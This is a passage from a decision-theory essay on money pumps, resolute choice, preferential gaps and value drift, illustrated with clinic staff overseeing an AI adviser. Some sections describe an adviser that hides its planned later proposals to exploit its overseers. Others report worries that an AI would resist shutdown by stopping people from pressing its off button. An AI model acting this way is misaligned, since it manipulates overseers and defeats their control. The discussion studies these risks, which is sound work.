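Dougherty admits that this covers fewer cases. Jones's preference between flavours must not depend on how much ice cream she has, and accepting one swap must not affect her decisions about the others. The goods also have to come in separate units. The clinic can't hold one unit of setting 0 and one of setting 20, so this pump would not work there.

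### Whether the premises hold

The upfront pump still requires Mr S to trust his future choices, but only as long as he has made no mistakes. This is a modest assumption, and it is hard to see how someone with circular preferences could object to it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then argue by contradiction. Suppose it would be rational to refuse to pay the fee. Mr S would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so he would still be rational and trust himself. Suppose it would be rational to refuse B as well. He would then expect to take C at the third offer. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would not be rational, and he would take B. He also prefers A− to B, so refusing to pay the fee would not be rational either.

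A more controversial premise is *decision-tree separability*, the claim that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, not on options they have already passed up. On this premise, when Mr S chooses between A and C at the third offer, how he got there doesn't affect which choice is rational.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this treats people as if they had no memory. But separability allows Mr S to remember everything, and requires only that a memory not change his choice unless it bears on the options he still has. If he could stick to a plan of refusing every offer, he would keep A for free, but at the third offer he would have to turn down a job he prefers. The question of resolute choice is whether that can be rational.

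Mr S could also try to escape by describing the outcomes more finely. He might say that he prefers A− to B in general, but prefers B to "A−, when I could have kept A for free". He would then refuse the fee. A comment on another forum post, *a confusion about preference orderings*, makes the related point that the argument assumes past trades do not affect which trades people now want.

Gustafsson replies that if people could describe outcomes however they liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if a rational person has to be indifferent between them. In his view, Mr S has to be indifferent to the missed chance of keeping A, because Mr S knows he would not have kept it anyway, and caring about that chance for its own sake means caring about a sunk cost. This proposal limits what people may reasonably want, which Gustafsson acknowledges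 a purely formal theory of choice would not do.

He seems right about Mr S, though overseers sometimes have a better reason to care how they reached an outcome. An adviser that has led them in a circle once may do so again. But that risk affects what they can expect from now on, so an honest description of the outcome should already include it.

### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Even if the whole argument works, it shows only that people with circular preferences can be exploited. Rabinowicz doubts that this makes them irrational. He compares them to a man who expects someone to brainwash him into doubting a claim that the evidence supports. The man is right not to trust his future opinion. But a bookmaker can sell him some bets now and another after the brainwashing, so he loses money whatever happens. He foresees this, and there is nothing wrong with his present beliefs.

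A married couple can be exploitable too. Suppose they own everything jointly and either can make a trade. The wife likes y best, then x, then z, and the husband prefers z to y. A trader can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x. The couple ends up back with x and less money, although neither spouse has circular preferences. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times can be like this couple. It may be good for the earlier and later selves to coordinate, but he doesn't think rationality requires it.

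Gustafsson holds that nobody should be rational merely by luck, so preferences are irrational if they would force someone to choose irrationally in some possible situation, even if that person never meets a department head like this one. He also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could keep for free, an assumption that Rabinowicz's examples challenge. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper.

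The examples are less convincing as a defence of Mr S. The couple loses because husband and wife disagree, and the man who expects brainwashing loses because his later judgement will be worse. Mr S has the same preferences throughout and expects to keep them, so it is hard to blame his loss on anything but those preferences. The money pump therefore somewhat strengthens the case against circular preferences, though it doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks there are good reasons to have them.

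### What an adviser would have to disclose

The condition that people know the series in advance matters a great deal when an AI system makes the offers, because the system may have planned several proposals ahead. If it does not disclose the later ones and the overseers lose out, nobody can conclude that the overseers' preferences were at fault.

Suppose the adviser offers the clinic a free trial of new triage software in place of the old. The staff prefer the new software to the old, and the old to having none. They don't know that the adviser plans to end the trial after a month and then offer to reinstall the old software for $10,000. They accept the trial, and a month later they pay for software they could have kept for free, even though their preferences were transitive throughout. If they had known about the second offer, they could have refused the trial.

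Disclosing the series in advance restores the condition, but a list of proposals is not enough. The standard pump and the one with repeated offers contain the same three swaps and differ only in what happens after a refusal. With foresight, Mr S ends up with a better job in the first but loses money in the second. Overseers therefore also need to know whether refused proposals will come back, whether accepting one rules out others, and which changes they can undo.

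The adviser then has to do what it said it would. Gustafsson mentions a suggestion by Briggs (2010) that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the other person expects, not which of them knows more. On that view, an adviser that honestly discloses its plan and later changes it also breaks the condition.

Some advisers will have no plan to disclose, because they work out each proposal only after seeing the results of the previous one. Such an adviser may know no more about the series than its overseers do, in which case it isn't taking advantage of them. But the overseers still can't reason backward from the final choice, because nobody can describe it.

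A series with no last proposal can lead even people with sensible preferences into a loss. For example, someone might offer you a little more money each time you say yes, but make you give it all back and pay a fee if you never say no. You would lose money by accepting every offer, even though each one seems right to accept. Gustafsson shows that rationality can't require you to accept every offer, since you would then foresee the loss and refuse the first one. He gives only a tentative answer to what you should do instead, because any stopping point seems arbitrary. Overseers who want to use foresight should therefore ask for a series with a last proposal.

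If the series has an end and the adviser discloses all of it, overseers who can rank every outcome consistently are safe from money pumps. By using backward induction, they will reach the outcome they like best among those available. Overseers with circular preferences have no such guarantee, because the upfront pump works even on people who know everything about it.

Even consistent overseers have to predict their own choices correctly, and preferences stay fixed in every pump described here. Clinic staff who hold the initial standard and see all 20 proposals will expect to stop at setting 5, so they will accept the first change, whether or not they will still hold that standard when they get there.

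## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan against a later preference

In the upfront pump, Mr S could keep job A for free by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan, even when the third offer is job C, which he prefers to A. This would be *resolute choice*, which means following a plan even where one would have chosen otherwise without it.

### Four ways to choose over time

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who likes to stream a TV show in her coffee break. Beforehand, she would most like to watch one episode and get back to work, and she would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she would rather watch another. After the second, she wishes she had stopped at one. What she watches depends on how she chooses:

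| Way of choosing | How it works | What she watches |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | She judges each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make | Two episodes |
| Naive | She starts on the best plan without asking whether she will keep to it | Two episodes |
| Foresighted | She predicts her later choices and picks the best outcome they allow | Nothing |
| Resolute | She starts on the best plan and keeps to it | One episode |

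When Mr S used backward induction, he was choosing with foresight, which philosophers usually call sophisticated choice. Myopic and naive choosers reach the same outcome here, but they differ when a good plan begins with an unpleasant step, which the naive chooser takes and the myopic chooser refuses.

Resolute choice also differs from precommitment. A viewer who sets her laptop to lock after one episode prevents herself from watching a second, and a worker who joins a pension scheme with a withdrawal penalty makes it more expensive to take money out. The resolute viewer stops after one episode even though she could watch the second without penalty.

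### McClennen's case for being resolute

Edward McClennen, who set out the theory in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argues that resolute people do better by their own standards than foresighted ones. The viewer prefers one episode to none before, during and after her break, but if she relies on foresight she watches none, because she expects not to stop at one. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of the book, McClennen adds that foresighted people will sometimes pay someone a fee to act for them, even though they would do better, whatever happens, by acting for themselves.

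The clinic can show the same thing with preferences that never change. The staff again prefer the higher of two settings if they are fewer than ten apart, and the lower otherwise. With foresight, they refuse all 20 changes. Resolute staff could plan to stop at setting 9, which they prefer to setting 0. Once there, they would have to refuse setting 10, although they would prefer it to 9. They could also keep this plan whether or not the adviser's list included the change from 19 to 20, which determined what foresighted staff chose.

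Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains what is at stake through three conditions that McClennen formulated:

- A plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable while one carries it out.
- A person aims for the same outcome whether she has to make one choice or several.
- A person treats each later choice as a new one between the options that remain.

All three conditions sound reasonable, but the viewer cannot meet them all. If she is naive, she abandons her plan halfway. If she is foresighted, she watches nothing, although she would choose to watch one episode if she could make the whole decision at once. If she is resolute, she doesn't treat the second episode as a new decision, so she gives up the last condition, which is the separability premise of the money-pump argument.

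Some critics reply that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so the viewer who means to stop at one episode will watch two. Gauthier (1994) gives a good answer in *Assure and Threaten*. He holds that an act is possible for a rational person if she would do it, or at least might, given sufficient reason. Being rational does not limit what she can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. The viewer can therefore stop at one episode, and the remaining question is whether having a plan gives her sufficient reason to stop.

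Verbeek doubts that doing better proves the resolute viewer rational. He draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who argues that people cannot pick a method of choice by its results, because doing so already relies on a method of choice. Verbeek concludes that each way of choosing can be acceptable in some circumstances. So McClennen has shown that resoluteness can lead to better results, but he wanted to show more than that.

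### Which plan to adopt

A resolute person needs a plan, and circular preferences make it hard to choose one. Whichever job Mr S plans to end up with, he prefers another. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it beats. This excludes A−, because Mr S prefers A both to A− and to B, the only job that A− beats. He may still aim for A, B or C. If he aims for A and is resolute, he avoids the upfront pump.

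The rule doesn't protect him if he is naive. In the standard pump, he might plan to make two swaps and stop at B. By the third offer, A is no longer available, so the rule no longer excludes A−. Since he prefers A− to B, he pays to make the third swap.

White takes up Erik Carlson's suggestion that the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If this is setting 300, going on to 301 would leave him worse off than stopping at some earlier setting would have.

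If he can't say which of two settings he prefers, he can consider a series of widely spaced settings, such as every fiftieth. If he clearly prefers 300 to all the lower ones in the series, but clearly likes 350 less than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. Carlson advises using the narrowest spacing that gives a definite answer.

At the clinic, Carlson's rule picks setting 9. The staff prefer it to every lower setting, and they like setting 10 less than setting 0. But setting 9 is worth only 0.9 under the clinic's initial formula, compared with 2.5 for setting 5. Resoluteness would keep the staff from going past setting 9, but it doesn't ensure that the plan they keep to is a good one.

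### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how Mr S manages to turn down job C. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them. According to one, people follow a plan only as long as they don't prefer to abandon it, which doesn't help Mr S at the third offer.

The simplest objection is that Mr S chooses against his preference. Gustafsson argues that the descriptions of the jobs should already include everything Mr S cares about, so if he still prefers C, he has nothing left to weigh against that preference. A defender could point out that without the plan Mr S would have ended up with A−, which is worse than A. Gustafsson says this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the third offer the alternative to A is C, not A−.

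Mr S might instead change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he likes A best and gladly refuses every offer. But if he has to give up his circular preferences to avoid paying, there was probably something wrong with them. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is a further option, which the original pump doesn't include. A new pump could include it at a price so high that Mr S would rather pay the fee.

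A third explanation is that adopting the plan makes Mr S unable to break it. This is hard to believe, since people can usually break their plans. If he did remove his later options, he would be precommitting, and again, he has no opportunity to do that in the original pump.

Perhaps Mr S has a preference about his preferences. He still likes C better than A, but he wants to be steadfast, and this wish outweighs that preference. Gustafsson answers that if steadfastness matters to Mr S, he should take it into account when he compares the jobs.

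The last explanation treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. Mr S compares "A, having kept to my plan" with "C, having broken it", and prefers A. Gustafsson asks why Mr S should care about having kept to the plan. He made it to avoid the fee, and by the third offer he has already avoided it. Leaving the plan aside, he preferred C to A when he made the plan and still does. Gustafsson thinks that merely having decided to do something gives nobody a reason to do it.

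Two of these objections, that Mr S shouldn't choose against his preference and that he shouldn't care about a plan for its own sake, are unlikely to persuade McClennen. Both depend on the premise that only what lies ahead of Mr S can matter, which McClennen denies.

The objection to changing one's preferences is the strongest, because it needs no such premise. It also applies to the versions in which Mr S cares about being steadfast. If he cares enough to turn down C, then he no longer prefers C, all things considered, and his preferences among the outcomes he actually faces are no longer circular. So anyone who defends circular preferences by appealing to resoluteness has to say that Mr S still prefers C, all things considered, and is right to refuse it.

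### Reasons for keeping to a plan

Quinn took a similar view of the self-torturer. According to White, Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds people if they correctly foresaw all the facts when they made it, including what they would later prefer. The man who planned to stop at setting 300 knew that he would want to go on to 301. When he does want to, he has learned nothing new, so he has no ground for changing his mind.

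Overseers can test a reason for changing the plan by checking whether they already knew it when they made the plan. If the clinic's staff plan to stop at setting 5, they may reconsider when an audit finds fewer triage errors than they had assumed, but not merely because setting 6 would free another million dollars, since they knew that from the start.

Gauthier's argument concerns plans that leave you better off. Suppose your neighbour's crops will be ready a week after yours, and you would each do better by harvesting together. You are about to sell up and move to Florida, so once he has helped you, you will gain nothing by helping him. He knows this, and he can tell when you are lying, so he will help only if you sincerely assure him that you will return the favour. You can't be sincere if you expect to have no reason to help him. Gauthier concludes that you should take your reasons from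 the best course of action you can choose as a whole, which includes giving the assurance and honouring it.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes Gauthier's test for whether to honour an assurance. When the time comes, you should honour it unless doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never given it. Mr S can apply the same test to his plan at the third offer. Following the plan gives him A, and without it he would have A−, so he should turn down C.

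The argument is weak in the case of the TV viewer. Once she wants a second episode, she also prefers a way of deliberating that allows this one exception, so she no longer thinks keeping to her plan is the best policy. McClennen suggests treating her earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperating. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* replies that if they are separate people, the later one never agreed to anything, and if they are the same person, she has simply changed her mind.

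Mr S doesn't have this problem, because his preferences stay the same. But Gauthier refers to the best course of action, and Mr S doesn't have one, because his preferences among plans form a cycle. He prefers the plan to end up with C over the plan to keep A, the plan for B over the plan for C, and the plan to keep A over the plan for B. Gauthier's test gives him a reason to stick to the plan he has made, but it can't show that the plan was the best one.

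The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented in 1983, also raises a problem for Gauthier and McClennen. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You can keep the money whether or not you drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen think you should form the intention and then drink the toxin, which many people find completely counter-intuitive.

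Michael Bratman thinks there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and that people should ask how they will see matters once the plan is over. Other things being equal, they should not change a plan if they will regret the change. His theory does not require drinking the toxin, because someone who leaves it undrunk has a million dollars and nothing to regret. The self-torturer, on the other hand, can expect that if he goes one setting further whenever he wants to, he will keep doing so and end up in agony.

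The weak point in Bratman's condition is the word "again". Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at setting 25, decides when she gets there to stop at 26 instead, and does. It is hard to see what she would regret. The condition therefore works best for people who have reason to think that one exception will lead to more. The clinic's staff would have such a reason if they had already moved their line once.

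The philosopher Richard Holton recommends not reopening the question. People make resolutions to withstand temptations they expect, and he thinks it can be reasonable not to reconsider when the temptation arrives. This doesn't answer Gustafsson's charge against Mr S, because Gustafsson takes a preference to be how someone would rank the options if he compared them. By that definition, Mr S prefers C even if he never thinks about it. But Holton's advice is easy for an organisation like the clinic to follow, because it can leave setting 6 off the agenda.

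Keeping to an earlier plan is not always right. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* takes an example from Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural but then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may reflect what she really cares about better than her plan did.

### People who never made a plan

White objects that none of these accounts covers a self-torturer who has no plan. Suppose he assumes that he will stop at some point before the pain gets too bad, but takes the money every week until he reaches setting 1,000. He has broken no resolution, yet he has plainly gone wrong. Failing to plan isn't his main mistake, because he would have avoided that mistake if he had happened to stop in good time without a plan.

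Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, offer an explanation that does not depend on plans. The man wants a relatively pain-free life, which is a vague project, like writing a good book. An author has to spend many hours writing, but she doesn't have to write in any particular hour. Likewise, the man has to refuse the money at some point, but not in any particular week. If he never refuses, his conduct as a whole is irrational, even though no single choice was. He is sometimes allowed to turn down money he would prefer to take, because he could not otherwise succeed.

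They also use smoking to answer Arntzenius and McCarthy, who think that the self-torturer will reach a point where the extra pain outweighs the extra money. Suppose that every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is then like the one before, so there is no such point. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a tipping point in every case, but a less convincing defence of the smoker's preferences. If he thinks that the pleasure of a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the risk, he should think the same about each cigarette, because the choices are all alike.

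*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have the aims that Tenenbaum and Raffman describe. It seems strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency. People's interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, so less pain is always better. If that is right, even a tiny increase in pain counts against turning up the self-torturer's dial. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that their case for revising the theory of rational choice fails if vague projects merely produce versions of the paradox of the heap. He thinks the case does fail for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

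White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman do not explain when someone may pass up the better option. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office is leaking, and staying at your desk is likely to shorten your life considerably. You have hours of work to do on an article, but you could do it just as well at home, so it would be absurd to stay. One obvious restriction is that you must take an option that greatly helps one project if refusing the other option harms none. But this would also require the self-torturer to take the money every week, since each payment helps him a great deal and no single increase in current makes an appreciable difference to his comfort.

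His own solution is to ask what plan the man could reasonably have made. Roughly, you should not take a step if all of the following hold:

- You once knew enough to plan for it.
- No reasonable plan that is still open to you would have included it.
- A reasonable plan that is still open to you would have excluded it.
- Nothing relevant has since changed in a way you could not have foreseen.

If the dial had only settings 799 and 800, choosing 800 for an extra $10,000 would be fine. But the man could have stopped at 300, so planning to reach 800 would have been foolish. For that reason, he shouldn't go to 800 even if he never made a plan.

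Resolute choice requires people to consider options they have already passed up, which looks like the mistake of caring about sunk costs. White defends it with the example of a promise to buy milk on the way home. If the nearest shop has closed early, you may go home without the milk. If you missed closing time because you were in the pub, you should walk to the shop further away. The walk is equally inconvenient in both cases, but in the second it is your fault that you have to make it.

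In the same way, White holds the self-torturer responsible for everything he has done since setting 0. When he moves from 399 to 400, he also completes a move from 0 to 400, and he has to be able to defend that. White notes that Andreou makes a related suggestion, to pay attention to the different descriptions that fit a single act. When the clinic's staff approve the sixth change, they cut review by five percentage points, and they also finish cutting it from 100 per cent to 70.

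The milk example shows that past choices can matter to what people owe each other. It is weaker evidence about someone who, like the self-torturer, answers only to himself. Overseers are more like the person who made the promise, because they answer to patients for the end result of the whole series of changes.

White's rule would suit many overseers because they often have no plan when an AI adviser makes its first suggestion. At each later step, they could ask whether they would have agreed at the start to a plan that went this far. The rule doesn't apply, though, if the adviser kept its later proposals to itself, because the overseers could not have planned for them. It also may not help people who have already gone much too far. White is unsure whether a plan to reach setting 999 would have been any more unreasonable than a plan to reach 998.

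### A good policy for people with bad preferences

This debate contains two easily confused questions. One is whether resolute choice rebuts the charge that circular preferences are irrational. The other is whether people with such preferences would do well to be resolute. Someone with an unreasonable fear of dogs may be wise to take a route to work that avoids them, but that doesn't make the fear reasonable.

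Gustafsson rejects all six versions of resolute choice as answers to money-pump arguments, but most of his objections do not count against being resolute as a way to avoid losing money. For example, if the clinic's staff came to prefer setting 5 as soon as they had planned to stop there, they would concede that their old preferences were faulty, but they would still stop at setting 5. Mr S has no way to remove his later options in the pump, but a real clinic may be able to create one.

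The objection to choosing against one's preference doesn't settle both questions, although it is odd to recommend a policy that requires irrational choices. Suppose Gustafsson is right that refusing C would be irrational. Mr S could avoid that irrationality by using backward induction, but he would then pay for a job that he could have kept for free, which Gustafsson also treats as a sign of irrationality. As long as Mr S has these preferences, he will be open to criticism whatever he does, so he may as well keep his money.

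Overseers also have reasons to keep to a plan even if they don't care about it for its own sake. If the clinic's staff break one limit they have set, they will find it harder to believe they will keep the next. An adviser that can predict their responses may start to plan its proposals on the assumption that their refusals won't last. These are future harms, so Gustafsson can accept them as reasons.

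The practical objection to resolute choice is that people may fail at it. If staff accept early changes because they trust themselves to stop, but then don't, they end up where naive choosers do. Suppose the clinic's staff will either stop at setting 5, for a value of 2.5, or slide all the way to a value of −20. Planning to stop at 5 is then better than refusing the first change only if their chance of keeping to the plan is more than eight in nine.

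## Chains that pass through options nobody can rank

Unlike Mr S, who can always say which of two jobs he prefers, overseers often can't rank two proposals. When they can't, a chain of changes can end badly even if their preferences never form a cycle.

Suppose the clinic has money for either a night phone line to a nurse or nurse visits to housebound patients, but not both. The staff have no preference between them. They may be indifferent, meaning that they regard the two as equally good. To find out, the adviser can improve one option slightly, say by adding an interpreter to the phone line, and ask again. Indifferent staff will now prefer the phone line, because any small advantage breaks a tie. If the staff still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that a small improvement to one option does not remove.

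*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* uses an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. You may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first, but it still might not taste better than the coffee.

Failing this test need not mean that the staff are confused. They would contradict themselves if "no preference" always meant "equally good", because the visits would then be as good as the line with an interpreter and also as good as the line without one. People who accept that their rankings have gaps avoid this contradiction. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) analyses three versions of the test and concludes that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice. Arguably, they reveal one only if people's rankings have no gaps.

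### A chain with no losing step

Call the phone line with an interpreter A+, the line without one A, and the home visits B. The staff prefer A+ to A, and they have a gap between B and each version of the line. The clinic starts with A+, and the adviser proposes two changes:

1. Replace A+ with B.
2. Replace B with A.

The staff don't regard either change as a loss, so they may accept both. If they do, they will have the same phone line they started with, but without the interpreter.

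This is a chain of permissible swaps rather than improvements, because nobody judges either change to be better than what came before. If preferences are transitive, a chain of real improvements ends above its starting point, but a chain of changes that are merely "not worse" might not.

An adviser could easily present the two swaps as progress by reporting that the first will bring care to 300 housebound patients and the second will let 2,000 people a year call a nurse at night. Both reports would be true, and the adviser need not intend to mislead anyone. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, warns that an AI may describe one option as better when people could reasonably commit to either. People's behaviour doesn't reliably show which cases are like this, because someone who can't rank tennis against soccer but commits to tennis will keep choosing it, just like someone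 who always preferred it. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag choices in which the options serve different kinds of value and neither is clearly better.

The philosopher John Broome finds the same pattern in the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. It is then permissible for Abraham to set out for the mountain, and permissible for him to turn back when he gets there. But doing both is worse than staying at home, because it puts Isaac through the journey for nothing.

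Philosophers call this kind of series a single-souring money pump, since one option comes back in a slightly worse form. Unlike the pumps that caught Mr S, it doesn't force anyone to lose, because the staff could keep A+ or stop at B. But knowing both proposals in advance doesn't fully protect them, because they can't use backward induction to predict what they will do at the second one.

The staff could protect themselves by accepting only changes they prefer to what they have. They would then keep A+, but they could also miss clear gains. Suppose the clinic's north branch has A and could swap it for B+, home visits with a physiotherapist, while its south branch has B and could swap it for A+. The staff can't rank the options in either swap, so they refuse both. If they had accepted both, the clinic would still have one phone line and one visiting service, and both would be better.

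*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent whose preferences leave some options unranked will follow a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, had earlier seen nothing wrong with an agent that never swaps anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, but he withdraws that view in the paper.

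### Never take less than you have turned down

A less restrictive rule, which some philosophers call the Caprice rule, allows swaps between options that people can't rank but forbids taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. If the staff swap A+ for B, they have turned down A+, so they must then refuse to swap B for A, which they like less than A+. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they have none between A and B.

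The rule never requires people to choose against a preference if they know what choices lie ahead, predict their own decisions correctly, and have transitive preferences among the options they can rank. Suppose that after giving up A+, the staff had to choose between A and C, a phone line that opens only at weekends, which they like less than A. The rule excludes A, so they would have to choose C against their preference. But both options are worse than A+, so if they had seen this choice coming, they would not have given up A+.

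If an unexpected budget cut ends the visits and leaves only A and C, the rule forbids both. The staff should obviously take A, so a workable version of the rule needs an exception for unforeseen losses.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that money pumps give little reason to expect capable AI systems to lose their preferential gaps, since following the rule protects them without making them act against their preferences. He is responding to a popular argument that a capable system will avoid strategies that leave it worse off by its own preferences, and so will maximise expected utility. This means giving every outcome a score, weighting the scores by probability and choosing the option with the highest total. A system with preferential gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because scores would rank every pair of options. People worry that an expected-utility maximiser would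 resist being shut down.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal version for agents that choose between whole plans. The agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when uncertain about future events. If it ran both branches of the clinic, it would not plan to refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better.

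### Whether a past offer should matter

Gustafsson discusses a closely related policy, the *conservative approach*, which is to follow a plan as long as you do not prefer to abandon it. Following this policy never requires people to choose against a preference, but he objects, as he does to Mr S's plan, that only the options still open should matter. By the time the adviser proposes A, the clinic no longer has A+, and the staff have no preference between the two remaining options, so he sees nothing irrational in taking A.

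He thinks the mistake was the first swap instead, because it exposed the staff to the risk of ending up with A and could not lead to anything they prefer to A+. A cautious person would therefore have kept A+.

Caution of this kind stops the two-step chain, but Gustafsson has designed another pump that exploits it. Suppose the clinic has the phone line and the adviser makes four offers, the first of which is to leave the line alone for a fee. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves the line as it is. Working back from the last offer gives:

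| Offer | If the staff accept | If they refuse | What cautious staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: visits, for $1,000 | Visits, minus $1,000 | Line | Either, because they can't rank these |
| Third: visits, for free | Visits | Line, or visits minus $1,000 | Accept, because refusing risks the fee and leads to nothing they prefer |
| Second: keep the line, for $2,000 | Line, minus $2,000 | Visits | Either, because they can't rank these |
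| First: keep the line, for $1,000 | Line, minus $1,000 | Line minus $2,000, or visits | Pay, because refusing risks the larger fee and leads to nothing they prefer |

They pay $1,000 for a phone line that they could have kept for free. Staff who follow the Caprice rule avoid this. Once they have refused to pay $1,000 for the line, they will not pay $2,000 for it, and once they have refused free visits, they will not pay for visits. So if they refuse the first offer, they end up with either the line or the visits and pay no fee.

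The dispute is therefore about whether people may take past offers into account. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that people who pump themselves in this way are no less rational than people who don't. Two clinics might both have to choose between A and B, after one gave up A+ and the other gave up B+. Choosing A would be a bad end for the first clinic, and choosing B would be a bad end for the second. If avoiding a bad end made a choice more rational, B would be the more rational choice for the first clinic and A for the second, although both face the same options. The paper treats choosing on this basis as a sunk-cost fallacy, like finishing a canal merely because you have already dug half of it.

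The paper also compares a person at two times to two parents choosing for their child. One parent picks A or B. The other then either keeps that option or swaps it for a slightly worse version of the one the first parent rejected. The child may end up with less than they could have had, even though neither parent chose irrationally.

The comparison is a good argument that no single choice has to be at fault. But these parents want the same things for their child, so they would have strong reason to agree on a rule that prevents the loss. According to the paper, people may use past offers to decide between options they can't rank, but they don't have to. Gustafsson likewise objects to the claim that rationality requires people to keep to the plan. As with resolute choice, the clinic can adopt the rule as a sensible policy even if rationality doesn't require it.

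### Recent arguments against gaps

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, challenge gaps without using a series of offers, so the Caprice rule is no answer to them. They rely on two principles about gambles:

- One gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.
- A gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

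An invented case shows how these can conflict with gaps. Suppose nobody can rank treatments A and B, and each has a slightly better version, A+ and B+. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether two patients both get A or both get B. In the second, one patient gets A+ and the other B+, and the toss decides who gets which. The second gamble gives each patient better prospects. But whichever outcomes we compare, under the second gamble one patient gets a slightly better version of the same treatment and the other gets a treatment we can't rank against the original. If the gap is wide enough, no outcome of the second gamble is better overall than any outcome of the first.

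Someone who accepts both principles therefore has to give up the claim that the two treatments are not equally good but neither is really better. Overseers could still have gaps in their preferences, since they may be unable to tell which option is better.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (January 2026), Elga and Gustafsson present a new money pump against people who care whether they know the odds, such as a patient who prefers a treatment with a known 50 per cent chance of success to either of two untested ones, although she knows that exactly one of the two would work. They show that such people will sometimes pay to avoid learning a fact, because they foresee that they would change their minds whatever they learned.

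The proof assumes that these people can rank every option, so it is not a direct reply to the Caprice rule. For people who can't, Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's earlier argument and a forthcoming paper of his. But their result means that ranking every option isn't enough to protect overseers from money pumps.

### Whether the gaps would close

People who follow the Caprice rule may come to behave as if they had no gaps in their preferences. After the staff swap A+ for B, they will always refuse A, just as they would if they preferred the visits. Petersen replies that carrying out an arbitrary choice is different from having a preference. Once a hungry and thirsty mule starts walking towards water, we can predict that it will drink, but it may still have been unable to rank water against hay.

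Some gaps can close in practice if an agent meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit to this. If the agent can rank options of the same kind but not of different kinds, it will always be free to choose among at least as many options as there are kinds. At the clinic, the staff would remain free to choose between the best phone line and the best visiting service.

Wentworth objected that this offers little reassurance to someone who wants to switch off an AI. Suppose a system has a gap between plans in which people press its off button and plans in which they don't. It might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, then carry it out by stopping anyone who tries. Petersen agreed that gaps alone do not make a system safe to shut down, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal for such systems adds further requirements.

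After the clinic's staff refuse A, the adviser might conclude that they prefer visits to any phone line, and stop proposing A+. The staff can prevent this by recording that they refused A because they had already given up something better.

### The records the rule needs

The Caprice rule depends on people remembering what they turned down, which is hard when a committee's members change. The list of rejected options can be short, though. Anything worse than a mediocre phone line is also worse than the best one, so the clinic needs to record only the best phone line and the best visiting service it has given up. The staff should keep the list themselves, because an adviser that kept it would control the evidence against its own proposals.

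Foresight is harder to get, especially if the adviser works out its proposals as it goes along. But the staff need it only to avoid situations where every remaining option is worse than something they gave up. They can recognise A as a worse version of A+ without it.

They do need to keep caring about the interpreter. If they stop, they will no longer regard A as worse than A+, and the rule will let them accept A.

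## Value drift: when each accepted change alters the standard for the next

The Caprice rule stops protecting the clinic's staff once they no longer care about the interpreter, and Gauthier's test gives the TV viewer no reason to stop once she has changed her mind. In both cases the standard changes partway through. If accepting one change alters the standard for the next, a chain can end badly even when everyone has consistent preferences, knows all the facts and judges each step correctly by the standard they hold at the time.

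In such a chain, each new state is better than the previous one by the standard the overseers held in that previous state, but the last state is worse than the first by the standard they held at the start.

The clinic's initial formula, k − k²/10, measures everything from full review. Suppose instead that staff get used to whatever they have. Staff at setting k treat k as normal, and they value setting j at

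(j − k) − (j − k)²/10.

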